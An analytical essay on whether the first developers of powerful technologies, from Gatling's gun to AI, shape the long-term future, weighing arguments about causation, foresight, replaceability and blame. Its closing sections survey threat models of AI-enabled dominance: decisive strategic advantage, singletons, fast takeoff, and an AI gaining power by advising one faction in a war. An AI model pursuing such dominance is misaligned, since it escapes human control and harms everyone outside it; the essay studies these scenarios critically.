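# Whether the First Developers of a Powerful Technology Can Shape Its Long-Term Future

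## What it means for a first developer to shape the future

A first developer is the person, company or state that first makes a technology work well enough to use. Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about how much first developers shape what comes after them. Some think they greatly influence how later generations live, while others think they were merely the first to build something that others would have built anyway. The question matters in practice today because several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability, and some of them have published statements about whom it should benefit.

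Richard Gatling invented the first practical machine gun, which he first patented in November 1862, but it did not have the effect he intended. In a letter that American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* dates to twelve years after the American Civil War, he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis in 1861 and the sick and wounded come back. Most of the dead had died of illness. He reasoned that a gun that let one man do the fighting of a hundred would "supersede the necessity of large armies" and so spare most men battle and disease. Armies bought the gun but did not shrink, and less than forty years after the letter, European states were sending millions of men against machine-gun positions.

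Gatling's design fared better than his hope for it. The US Army declared the Gatling obsolete in 1911, but engineers later returned to its rotating cluster of barrels, which keeps each barrel cooler, and to a motor drive like the one Gatling had tried in 1893. They used both in the Vulcan aircraft cannon, which was first demonstrated in 1956 alongside an old Gatling. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *M61A1 Vulcan Cannon*, the cannon fires 6,000 rounds a minute and has armed fighters such as the F-15 and F-16.

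It is harder to say how sincere the hope was. The blogger dynomight's *Maybe there's a pattern here?* dates Gatling's words to 1861, but Gatling was recalling that year, not writing in it. By the time he wrote them, he had been selling the gun for over a decade, and during the Civil War he had offered it to anyone who would pay, including the Confederacy. The Wright brothers' sincerity is similarly hard to judge. In a 1917 letter reprinted in Futility Closet's *Forward and Back* (2015), Orville Wright wrote that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible. Yet in 1905 Wilbur had written to Octave Chanute, a fellow pioneer of flight, that they stood ready to supply a machine "for use in war at once". The two statements are compatible if the brothers thought that scouting from the air would rule out surprise attacks, but inventors' later accounts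 of their own motives deserve some suspicion.

A handful of such stories doesn't establish a rule, either. dynomight's essay *Maybe there's a pattern here?* collects six inventors of this kind. When it appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that six cases picked to illustrate a theme cannot prove it. Other commenters thought one of the six, Alfred Nobel, had been partly right. He hoped for a weapon so terrible that war would become impossible, and nuclear weapons may well have kept the great powers from fighting each other since 1945.

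### Cause, control and credit

Saying that a first developer shaped the future can mean that they caused a later outcome, that they controlled it, or that they deserve credit or blame for it. They caused it if things would have gone differently without them, and they controlled it if the outcome followed what they wanted. People often confuse these claims, though establishing one does little to establish the others. A driver whose brakes fail causes a crash without controlling the car, and whether she deserves blame depends on whether she knew the brakes were faulty.

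Historians have argued for at least a century over what causes technological change. In Technology and Society's *Do Individuals Matter in the Shape and Direction of Technological Change?* (2025), the historian G. Pascal Zachary quotes S. C. Gilfillan, who saw no sign that any individual's genius had ever been necessary to an important invention. He also quotes D. Cardwell, who held that a long run of minor innovations lies behind every supposedly major one. Zachary suspects that this goes too far, and asks whether anyone can really think of Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs as replaceable. But he calls his essay a provocation more than a direct argument, and much of his evidence favours teams over lone inventors.

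Gatling fits the sceptics' account fairly well, because the trenches of the First World War would probably have looked much the same without him. Union soldiers had already fired a crank-operated "coffee-mill" gun in battle months before his patent, and the French developed a volley gun on a different principle. The armies of 1914 used Hiram Maxim's system of 1884, in which the barrel's recoil loads the gun.

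A first developer can make a large difference even if the technology was bound to come, by bringing it into the world before anyone has a defence against it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a "technology completion conjecture": unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, takes the conjecture seriously but points out that it leaves the order of arrival open. Order can matter a great deal. This is a form of path dependence, in which a later outcome depends on early events that could easily have gone otherwise. If people had invented vaccines before they began long ocean voyages, for example, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that followed European contact.

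To control an outcome, a developer must not only cause it but also foresee it, at least roughly, and have some means of bringing it about. Foresight is weakest for general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, mostly in ways devised by people other than their inventors. Electricity is the textbook example, since the engineers who built the first power stations did not plan the refrigerator or the hospital scanner.

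The economist Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, gives such technologies three properties: wide use, a capacity for continuing improvement, and a tendency to make further invention possible in the industries that adopt them. He then asks what the original inventor could have known. Inventors usually know what they can build and what it will cost. What they lack is "entrepreneurial knowledge", by which he means knowledge of what other firms and industries need or might themselves invent. His simplest model has two possible inventions, *j* and *k*, that are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone:

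V(j, k) > V(j) + V(k)

The extra value on the left makes the first invention historically important, but the inventor of *j* may not know about that value, because they do not know that *k* is possible or who might make it. Talking to other people does not always help. Bresnahan thinks that some of these connections are unknowable in advance, since two parties can hardly discuss a joint product when neither half exists. Once *j* is on the market, others can see it and work out what to add, but by then the inventor is only one of many people deciding what it is for. Sandberg describes a related problem called the Collingridge dilemma, in which the people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

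Credit and blame don't closely match either causation or control. Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the rifle that bears his name after fighting in an under-armed Soviet unit in 1941, asked in a 2012 letter whether he was guilty of the deaths it had caused. He had contributed to them, but he had no control over who carried the rifle seventy years later. Whether he was to blame depends on what he could have expected when he designed it and what else he might have done. People who made a real difference can also go uncredited. Zachary notes that James Watson, in his memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure, failed to credit Rosalind Franklin, who played a decisive part in it.

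### Channels of influence

When first developers do influence what happens later, they do it mostly through ownership, design, power or voice.

Ownership includes patents, secrecy and licences. A patent grants a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the invention. Secrecy has no fixed term but fails once someone else works out the invention. A licence lets others use the invention on stated conditions. In Bresnahan's model, the inventor's payoff is Vλ − r, where V is the value the invention creates, λ is the share of that value the inventor can claim, and r is the cost of the research. λ depends on patents, secrecy and first-mover advantage, which means any benefit of being first, whether or not it lasts.

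Earning a large share of the money from a technology, though, does not necessarily give its owner any say over how it is used. Gatling grew rich by selling to whoever would buy. To control use, an owner has to be willing to refuse sales or attach terms to them, and able to tell when a buyer breaks those terms. Governments sometimes override the owner. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1952 allows secrecy orders on patents that could harm national security, and Sandberg reports that these orders reduced later invention and commercial use even after officials had lifted them.

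Design means standards and defaults, the choices that later users inherit without having made them. Sandberg lists several ways in which an early arrival can gain such a hold. It can attract the investment and set the standard that later products have to meet, or gather so many users that newcomers struggle to compete. It can also colour public attitudes and the first regulations. Design differs from ownership in that nobody has to enforce it, and it can outlive its author, as Gatling's barrels did. (The web is the best-known modern case.)

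Lock-in is the far end of this process, a state in which a choice, a design or a set of values has become very hard to change. A country that drives on the right, for instance, would have to alter its junctions, signs and buses all at once to switch. Writers on AI often mean something much stronger. *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions. Under one of them, a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably persist for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel describes a more extreme case, in which a single AI system holds the highest authority in the world and its values never change. The everyday meaning is easy to confuse with Riedel's, but evidence that something is hard to change is not evidence that the case he describes will occur.

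Power means using the technology itself to hold others back. In 1882, according to American Heritage, 370 men of the British force in Egypt captured Alexandria with a few Gatling guns and held off thousands of rioters and Egyptian troops for four days. Britain held the power in that case, rather than the gun's inventor. Usually a private inventor creates a weapon and a state uses it. Much then depends on the size of the lead, the time or capability that separates the first developer from its nearest rival.

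A developer without any of these has only advice, warnings and professional rules left. After the First World War, Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian pioneer of flight, appealed to the League of Nations to ban aeroplanes as weapons and offered a prize of 10,000 francs for the best argument for a ban, but his appeal failed. The atomic scientists who petitioned the US president in July 1945 also failed. Even refusing to take part may achieve little. dynomight describes how the Verein für Raumschiffahrt, a German club of space enthusiasts, turned down an army contract in 1932 after a fierce internal debate. The army then hired several of the club's best members, beginning with the young Wernher von Braun, and by 1944 V-2 rockets were falling on London. Warnings do sometimes work. In 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, although Sandberg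 notes that few states seem to have wanted the weapon much.

### Why AI revived the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a slightly stricter definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" at most such work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a definition from expert surveys that requires a system to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, and another that adapts psychological tests to measure AI in ten areas of cognition, such as memory and reasoning.

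Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, 2025). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a higher threshold, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of humans. The higher threshold is more useful here because a first developer's rivals are companies and states, which might still defeat a system that can outthink any one person.

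Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Control over older inventions depended on how other people used them, but control over AI also depends on what the system itself does. Someone who built a powerful but misaligned system could cause enormous changes without controlling any of them.

The idea that being first might matter more in AI than in other technologies goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts his 1965 argument that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. If Good was right, its builders would have more influence over later technology than any earlier inventor had. This was speculation for decades, but Genewein and colleagues now describe human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest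 AI organisations. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will speed up AI research, so that each improvement hastens the next. They expect practical obstacles to slow such a process eventually, but do not claim to know when.

There is a more mundane reason too. Gatling shipped his guns and the buyer took over. An AI company often runs its most capable system on computers that it owns or rents and sells access to it, which means that it can change the system's behaviour or cut off a customer after the sale. Ownership, design and power could then sit in the same hands, an unusual combination for an inventor. (It does not hold for models that a developer releases for anyone to download.)

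But AI may turn out to be less special than this suggests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view AI as a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues summarize this view, AI's effects would be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

### The four views and where they part

There are four competing views of a first developer's role in shaping the future. The first is that inventors are responsible only for the invention, and users are responsible for how they use it. The second is that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI could determine the course of the future, for better or worse. The third is that competition determines it, because a developer who holds back out of caution or principle loses ground to one who doesn't. The fourth is that no developer should determine the future, even if it could.

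AI companies do not fit neatly into any one of the four views. OpenAI's charter commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, a very large ambition for a first developer. An older OpenAI post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also pointed to a charter clause about assisting other organisations instead of racing them in the late stages of development, which makes sense only if competition is a real danger. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* comes closest to the last of the four views, saying that the company does not want power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman rewrote the company's principles this year, with less about AGI and more about power.

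Much of the disagreement comes down to four points on which evidence is available:

1. How long leads last. A developer can fix the future only if its lead holds or grows, whereas the competitive view fits best with short ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so that a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. At that rate many others could soon afford what only the leader can do now. They make an exception for adversarial situations, such as cyber-defence, where yesterday's model may not be good enough, and those are the cases in which a lead matters most.

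2. Whether early designs persist. If they do, a first developer can have lasting influence without holding on to power at all, though perhaps not the influence it wanted.

3. Whether makers can bind later users. If they cannot, it is easier to say that inventors answer only for the invention. Sandberg's survey of technology bans offers some guidance. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, few people want it and a single body decides, and they tend to fail when it is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. Training the most advanced AI needs very large facilities, but the demand is strong, and falling costs would make any given level of ability steadily harder to contain.

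4. Whether AI differs from earlier inventions. If it does not, the records of wireless, the atomic bomb, genetic engineering and the web are a fair guide to what its first developers can expect. If AI can improve itself, or act for its owner without needing other people's cooperation, those records may understate what a first developer could do.

The objection that no developer should decide depends less on these points than the other views do. It concerns legitimacy, meaning the right rather than the power to make a decision that binds others. Evidence that first developers hold only short leads would make the objection less urgent but would not answer it.

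## The view that inventors answer only for the invention

The view that inventors answer only for the invention came up in an online forum debate over whether building AGI would be an act of aggression against everyone who never agreed to it. One commenter wrote that nobody can blame Marie Curie for the atomic bomb, or the Wright brothers for the bombs that planes have dropped on civilians. If someone later used AGI to run an army of robots, most people would consider whoever paid for the army to be the aggressor.

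Written out as an argument, the view runs like this:

1. Other people freely choose how to use an invention.
2. The inventor cannot foresee those choices.
3. If this inventor had not made it, someone else soon would have.
4. So an inventor's credit and blame stop at the invention, and later users answer for the rest.

Each of the three premises is a separate excuse. An inventor who admits to having foreseen some harm can still say that the user chose it or that it would have happened anyway, so an opponent has to answer all three.

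The commenter's example of Curie is stronger than that of the Wrights. Curie died in 1934, more than four years before chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, so she could not have been expected to foresee the atomic bomb. But the Wrights were offering their aeroplane for military use by 1905.

### When a later choice breaks the chain

Lawyers call a later event that cuts off an earlier person's responsibility a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that another person's act normally has this effect when it is free, deliberate and informed. If a shopkeeper with no reason for suspicion sells a kitchen knife, and the buyer knowingly and freely stabs a neighbour with it, the buyer is responsible for the stabbing and the shopkeeper is not.

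If the later act is not free or not informed, the person who acted earlier is still responsible for its results. An adult who leaves a gun out is still responsible if a child finds it and hurts someone. A patient who chooses a drug whose maker hid its side effects has not chosen to risk those effects.

Even when a later person acts freely and knows the facts, the earlier person may still be responsible. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the insecticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The SS men who gassed prisoners with it acted deliberately. The prosecution argued that Tesch had supplied the gas knowing what they used it for, and the court sentenced him and his deputy to death. It acquitted a technician from the firm. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, had told it that knowledge alone could not make the technician guilty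 if he had no power to stop or influence the supply.

A supplier can also be at fault without knowing of any particular crime, if the supply was careless because misuse was likely. Selling a rifle to a stranger who is shouting threats is wrong because of what the stranger may do next, so it would be strange to excuse the seller because the stranger then did it.

The premise about later choices therefore applies much better to an inventor who publishes a discovery and has no further part in it than to Gatling, who went on selling his gun to whoever would pay. Each sale was a new decision that he could have made differently. An AI company that runs its own system and sells access to it is in much the same position as a supplier with a regular customer. If the system carries out a long task with little supervision, the harmful step may be one that no user chose.

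### What the inventor could have known

The economist Tyler Cowen has made a well-known argument that people cannot foresee the long-run effects of a powerful new technology. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he wrote that when the printing press appeared, nobody had any real idea what it would change. It helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, and it also produced the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks it is a moot point whether the press can be blamed for those writings, and he says much the same of fire and fossil fuels. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, by which he means treating every specific story about the long run, including human extinction, as pretty unlikely.

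Cowen was asking how much to fear AI, not whether to blame its makers, but the premise about foresight relies on the same claim. If Gutenberg could not have foreseen the wars of religion, it makes little sense to hold him accountable for them.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to reason that because nobody can predict what will happen, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Having no idea what to expect from it would not reassure anyone.

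Alexander then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument. One candidate is an appeal to base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has wiped out humanity, which makes the risk look negligible. Alexander replies with a different base rate. By his count, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, and each time it has wiped out its predecessor. Choosing between the two base rates requires the kind of detailed argument about AI that Cowen distrusts. Another candidate is that extinction is only one possibility among many. Alexander answers that listing ninety-nine harmless things the aliens might want does not reduce the chance of an attack to one in a hundred, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

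This is a little hard on Cowen, who does not rest his whole case on uncertainty. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. He also argues that the calm of recent decades is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so standing still is not a safe alternative. Alexander barely addresses that argument, but he does weaken the appeal to uncertainty, which is the part inventors would want to borrow. Not knowing the consequences is a good excuse only for someone who had no reason to think they might be grave, so it does not excuse a hunter who fires into a thicket without checking whether anyone is behind it.

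Cowen also allows that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly, and much of what people blame inventors for happens in the short term. Gatling could know that his gun would kill people without foreseeing the trenches of 1914. Foresight can matter even when it is general. In his Nobel lecture of 1905, Pierre Curie said that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands, and wondered whether humanity was ready to profit from knowing nature's secrets. He hadn't predicted the bomb, but he had seen that such a discovery might do great harm, and went on to say that he expected more good than harm from it.

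Waiting until the effects are clearer does not solve the problem. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the dilemma Sandberg describes is named after him. While a technology is young, people could change it cheaply, but they don't know which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

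Collingridge concluded from the dilemma, which might seem to excuse inventors, that people who have to decide in ignorance should prefer options they can correct later and keep looking for signs that they were wrong. This advice doesn't require inventors to predict the future. But an inventor who could have chosen a design that others could withdraw or repair, and for convenience chose one that they could not, bears some responsibility even if the particular harm came as a surprise.

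### Whether someone else would have made it

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and sunspots, which it credits to four observers in 1611. The legal scholar Mark Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, puts the total at 148 cases. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, took such cases to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people work on the problem. He noted that this idea was itself an example, since writers had repeatedly rediscovered it over several centuries. His own list had more than 260 cases, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Multiple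 Discovery in Science*.

Lemley extends the argument to the inventors made famous by American schoolbooks. Alexander Graham Bell filed for his telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray. Eight different people have some claim to the steamboat. Edison found a better filament for a light bulb that others had already developed. Lemley says people keep arriving at the same inventions because many of them notice the same demand at once, or because a component such as a battery suddenly becomes cheap enough to make an old idea practical. Most inventions are also small steps from the last one, and the laws of physics limit the ways to make a thing work. He adds that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against people who developed the invention independently, not copiers.

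These numbers are less decisive than they look. The lawsuit figure shows that independent invention is common in patent disputes, but an independent inventor may have come up with the idea years after the patent holder, and many patents cover minor improvements. The list of 148 includes only cases with more than one inventor. Without a matching count of inventions that only one person made, it can't show what share of inventions someone else would have made anyway.

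Merton answered this by claiming that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Once a discovery is public, nobody has any reason to make it again, so a discovery made only once may be one that others would have made later. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers one of Merton's arguments for this among the more plausible, namely that scientists worry so much about priority because they know that someone else is likely to make the same discovery. That may well be true, but almost nothing could count against the theory, because a defender can always say that someone else would have made a one-off discovery later.

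A discovery that was kept secret makes a better test, since it could not have discouraged anyone else from pursuing it. Merton used the case of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries independently. This is good evidence that the discoveries did not depend on Cavendish, but weaker evidence that a replacement arrives *soon*, which the inventor's excuse requires. Cavendish found what is now Ohm's law in 1781, but Georg Ohm did not publish it until 1827.

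The form of an invention can vary as much as its timing. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that Lemley's argument wrongly assumes that simultaneous inventors had the same invention and were therefore interchangeable. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) describes critics with a related complaint, that the theory neglects the particular training and passion a person brings to the work. Zachary's essay in Technology and Society gives the example of Steve Jobs's conception of the smartphone, which combined messages, email, the internet, photography and film-making in one device. Without Jobs, someone would surely still have sold a pocket computer with a telephone in it, but its design could have been different.

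The history itself is also disputed. In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson accuse Lemley of getting his facts wrong about Edison, the Wrights, Watt's steam engine and Fleming's penicillin, among others. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complained of insults and personal attacks, and said that their argument looked odd on closer inspection. The dispute does not cover the longer lists, but it concerns the famous cases, which matter most to the question of whether first developers shape the future.

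Lemley's own account suggests that they sometimes do. He thinks the Wrights' aeroplane did not work very well, and that Glenn Curtiss and others soon built better ones, which the Wrights then delayed by more than a decade with patent lawsuits. He credits Watt with a particular version of the steam engine rather than with the idea. But Watt's broad patents drove other inventors to design around them, and Lemley says one of the resulting designs made steam engines practical, which is the opposite of the effect Watt would have wanted. If that is right, someone else could have replaced Watt and the Wrights as inventors, but it still mattered who came first, because that person owned the patent.

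Even if a replacement really was waiting, it isn't obvious that this excuses the inventor. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who badly needs work and is offered a job in chemical and biological warfare research. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a keener man who will push the research further. A strict utilitarian would tell George to take it, since the outcome would be slightly better. Williams disagreed, because he thought that what people do matters to them in a way that the total outcome does not capture. Someone else would do the work if George refused, but if he took the job, the weapons he helped to make would still be partly his work.

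The premise also undermines the view it is meant to support, which holds that inventors deserve credit and blame for what they invented. If being replaceable cancels responsibility for how an invention is used, it also cancels responsibility for the invention itself. Bell would deserve no credit for the telephone, since Gray had one too. Defenders of the view can use replaceability to argue that the world would have looked much the same without a certain inventor, but that is a claim about cause. They need a different argument to support a claim about blame.

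### Why blame and credit come apart

The argument's conclusion applies equally to credit and blame, but most people judge the two differently. For *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe stopped 78 people in a Manhattan park and randomly gave each person one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is the same, except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

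Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe repeated the experiment on 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and does not care what happens to his men. When the lieutenant's order sent them into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he had done so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave average ratings of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise on a scale from 0 to 6.

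These were small samples from one park, but the result has held up. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even wider gap: 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional, and 7.5 per cent the help. Blame averaged 5.18 and praise 2.44, this time on a scale from 1 to 6. The gap was wider among people in managerial jobs. The minority who called the harm unintentional still gave the chairman 3.70 for blame, while those who called the help unintentional gave him 2.32 for praise. An inventor who convinces the public that a foreseen harm was unintended may therefore get less blame, but is unlikely to escape it.

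The lieutenant's story also bears on later people's choices. The enemy shoots freely and deliberately, yet most people still held that the lieutenant had intentionally exposed his men. They were judging his part in the deaths, not the enemy's. The Hamburg court judged Tesch in a similar way.

None of this settles how people ought to judge. Knobe warns that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", and philosophers still disagree about whether the people in his experiments were making a mistake. If they were, a rule that treats credit and blame alike might usefully correct it by stopping people from punishing inventors for bad luck while ignoring their good luck. But Knobe and Dean Pettit later suggested a reasonable explanation for the pattern, which is that people compare an agent's attitude with the one they think the agent should have had. On this account, everyone should be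 at least reluctant to do harm and should want to help at least a little, so an indifferent agent can be blamed for harming but earns no credit for helping.

If that explanation is right, the invention-only view has the wrong rule. Under a better rule, inventors would get credit for good uses they aimed at and worked for, and blame for harms they foresaw and did not care about. They would get little of either for consequences they had no way to expect. This rule would also exclude a common inconsistency, in which a company takes credit for every patient its technology helps but blames every fraud committed with it on the fraudster alone.

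The experiments may apply only partly to real inventors. Knobe's chairman is told exactly what will happen and says he doesn't care. Most inventors know only what might happen, and many, perhaps including Gatling, sincerely hope for the best. Knobe did not test how people judge someone who takes a serious risk with regret.

### When makers discuss the uses while they build

The original poster in the forum debate rejected the comparison with the Wrights. People did not routinely discuss bombing cities from the air when the Wrights were building their aeroplane, the poster replied, whereas people working on AI already talk about controlling the future, capturing all the value in the world and "pivotal acts" (single drastic uses of AI, for instance to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system). The poster added that they cannot build AGI first and think about its uses afterwards, because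 a system with the wrong aims might do harm before anyone had decided what it was for. The poster compared them with the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, who in the poster's view had no right to claim that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had nothing to do with them.

The comparison is right about the Manhattan Project. Its staff were building a weapon for a government at war, so they could not disclaim responsibility for its being a weapon, whatever some of them later did to influence its use. The comparison fits AI less well. The commenter who had brought up Curie and the Wrights agreed that danger is more inherent in AI than in cars, but pointed out that AGI is not a military technology and that its inventor might honestly expect most people to use it for good. Unlike the bomb, which had one customer and one purpose, a general-purpose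 system has many of both, and its developers will have discussed only some of them.

The post author claimed only that nobody can separate invention and use neatly, which seems right but leaves room for some separation. A developer who has written at length about engineered viruses is not thereby responsible for a use that nobody imagined, but cannot plead ignorance of the uses discussed. A company that has described a particular misuse and then sells the system anyway knows far more than Gutenberg could have known. The remaining question is whether the company had the power to do anything about the misuse, since the technician in Hamburg was acquitted for lacking such power.

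Some AI developers have also given up the view that they answer only for the invention, whether or not they meant to, through commitments in their own documents. OpenAI's charter commits the company to benefiting all of humanity, which is a promise about how its technology will be used. A company cannot ask for trust based on that promise and then, if things go badly, say it was responsible only for the invention.

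## The view that a first developer of AI could fix the future's course

Some writers on AI think that the first developer of a sufficiently capable system might be able to decide how people live a thousand years later, which neither Gatling nor the Wrights could have done. The developer would have to become too powerful for anyone to stop, and then either stay that powerful or leave behind something that kept carrying out its wishes. Gaining dominance and keeping it need separate arguments, because many conquerors have won enormous power and soon lost it.

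### Gaining dominance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The lead needed depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the holder might need to be safe from any attack that others can make now or invent later.

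Someone could have this advantage and never use it. A human government might hesitate because it was unsure of winning, or because its members couldn't agree. Bostrom thought these problems would restrain an AI much less. An AI with a decisive advantage would therefore be more likely to form a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) finds this plausible but adds that an AI balancing several goals might not seek world power.

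Most accounts of how a developer could get so far ahead start from AI that does AI research. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, explains his idea of a "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He called the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, which is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes as little as minutes. According to Miles Brundage's review of the book, Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but thought people should take moderate and fast ones seriously. Critics have called his arguments for a fast takeoff circular, because they work only if some important part of the process is already fast.

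Self-improvement doesn't automatically widen a lead. Suppose that two developers follow the same path six months apart, and that their systems' ability doubles every year. The leader's system is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that the first takes twelve months, the next six and the next three. After a year the leader's system is still only 1.4 times as capable. After eighteen months it is twice as capable, and soon after the twenty-third month it is nearly nine times as capable, although the follower is still just six months behind. No real process could keep this up for long. But the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), has this kind of accelerating growth in mind when he says that even a small lead could soon become decisive. (RAND's term "decisive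 economic advantage" covers a similar feedback that works through the economy.)

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) describes how better AI might lead to military power. Once robots can do all physical work, he thinks, the leading economy could grow by tens of per cent a year. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would be almost fourteen times its original size after a decade, while one growing at 3 per cent would be about a third larger. The leader could then build more drones and missile interceptors than its rivals, as well as out-invent them. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown scientific limits and practical obstacles could slow this down, but says a decisive military advantage would not require "godlike" advances.

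Some people building AI have hoped for something similar. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies might "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

### Dominance without a sudden jump

People who expect AI to improve gradually often doubt that one developer could dominate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this case in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of the same reading group. The group was discussing an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader thought the team would need less than this, partly because it could steal as well as produce. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with only a modest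 fraction of world output. He also thought someone was more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with robbing everyone else. But he agreed that a very fast change, especially one that surprised most of the world, could give someone a decisive advantage. The leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need a smaller increase in productivity, but their assets are just as vulnerable to seizure.

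Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that gradual progress could also lead to dominance. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo reasoned that since that revolution began, a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. For example, the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten all the armies of 1910 together. No country ever got that far ahead, partly because spies and entrepreneurs carried blueprints and skills across borders. But if progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would give as much advantage as thirty years once did, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The leader would not have to out-invent the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone else's published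 ideas while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain the *ability* to dominate at 30 per cent or more, assuming progress was gradual in this sense.

A few months later he found a serious mistake in this argument. He had treated a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has a hundred ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds fifty ideas a year, it is two years behind. If better tools let it find five hundred a year, it is only about ten weeks behind. The faster research that makes a short lead so valuable also makes leads shorter. The effect is strongest when most new ideas are public. In Kokotajlo's example, a project discovers 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from published work, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

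He concluded that the more widely progress is spread, the less likely dominance becomes. He still thought dominance was probably more likely with AI than in earlier technological revolutions, and guessed that a single company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start could achieve it. If he is right, how concentrated AI research is matters at least as much as how fast it moves.

A leader might also use other people's strength. Members of Grace's reading group argued over Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Some objected that European diseases and many thousands of local allies had also helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, and that it might advise one side in a war between human factions and somehow end up in charge afterward.

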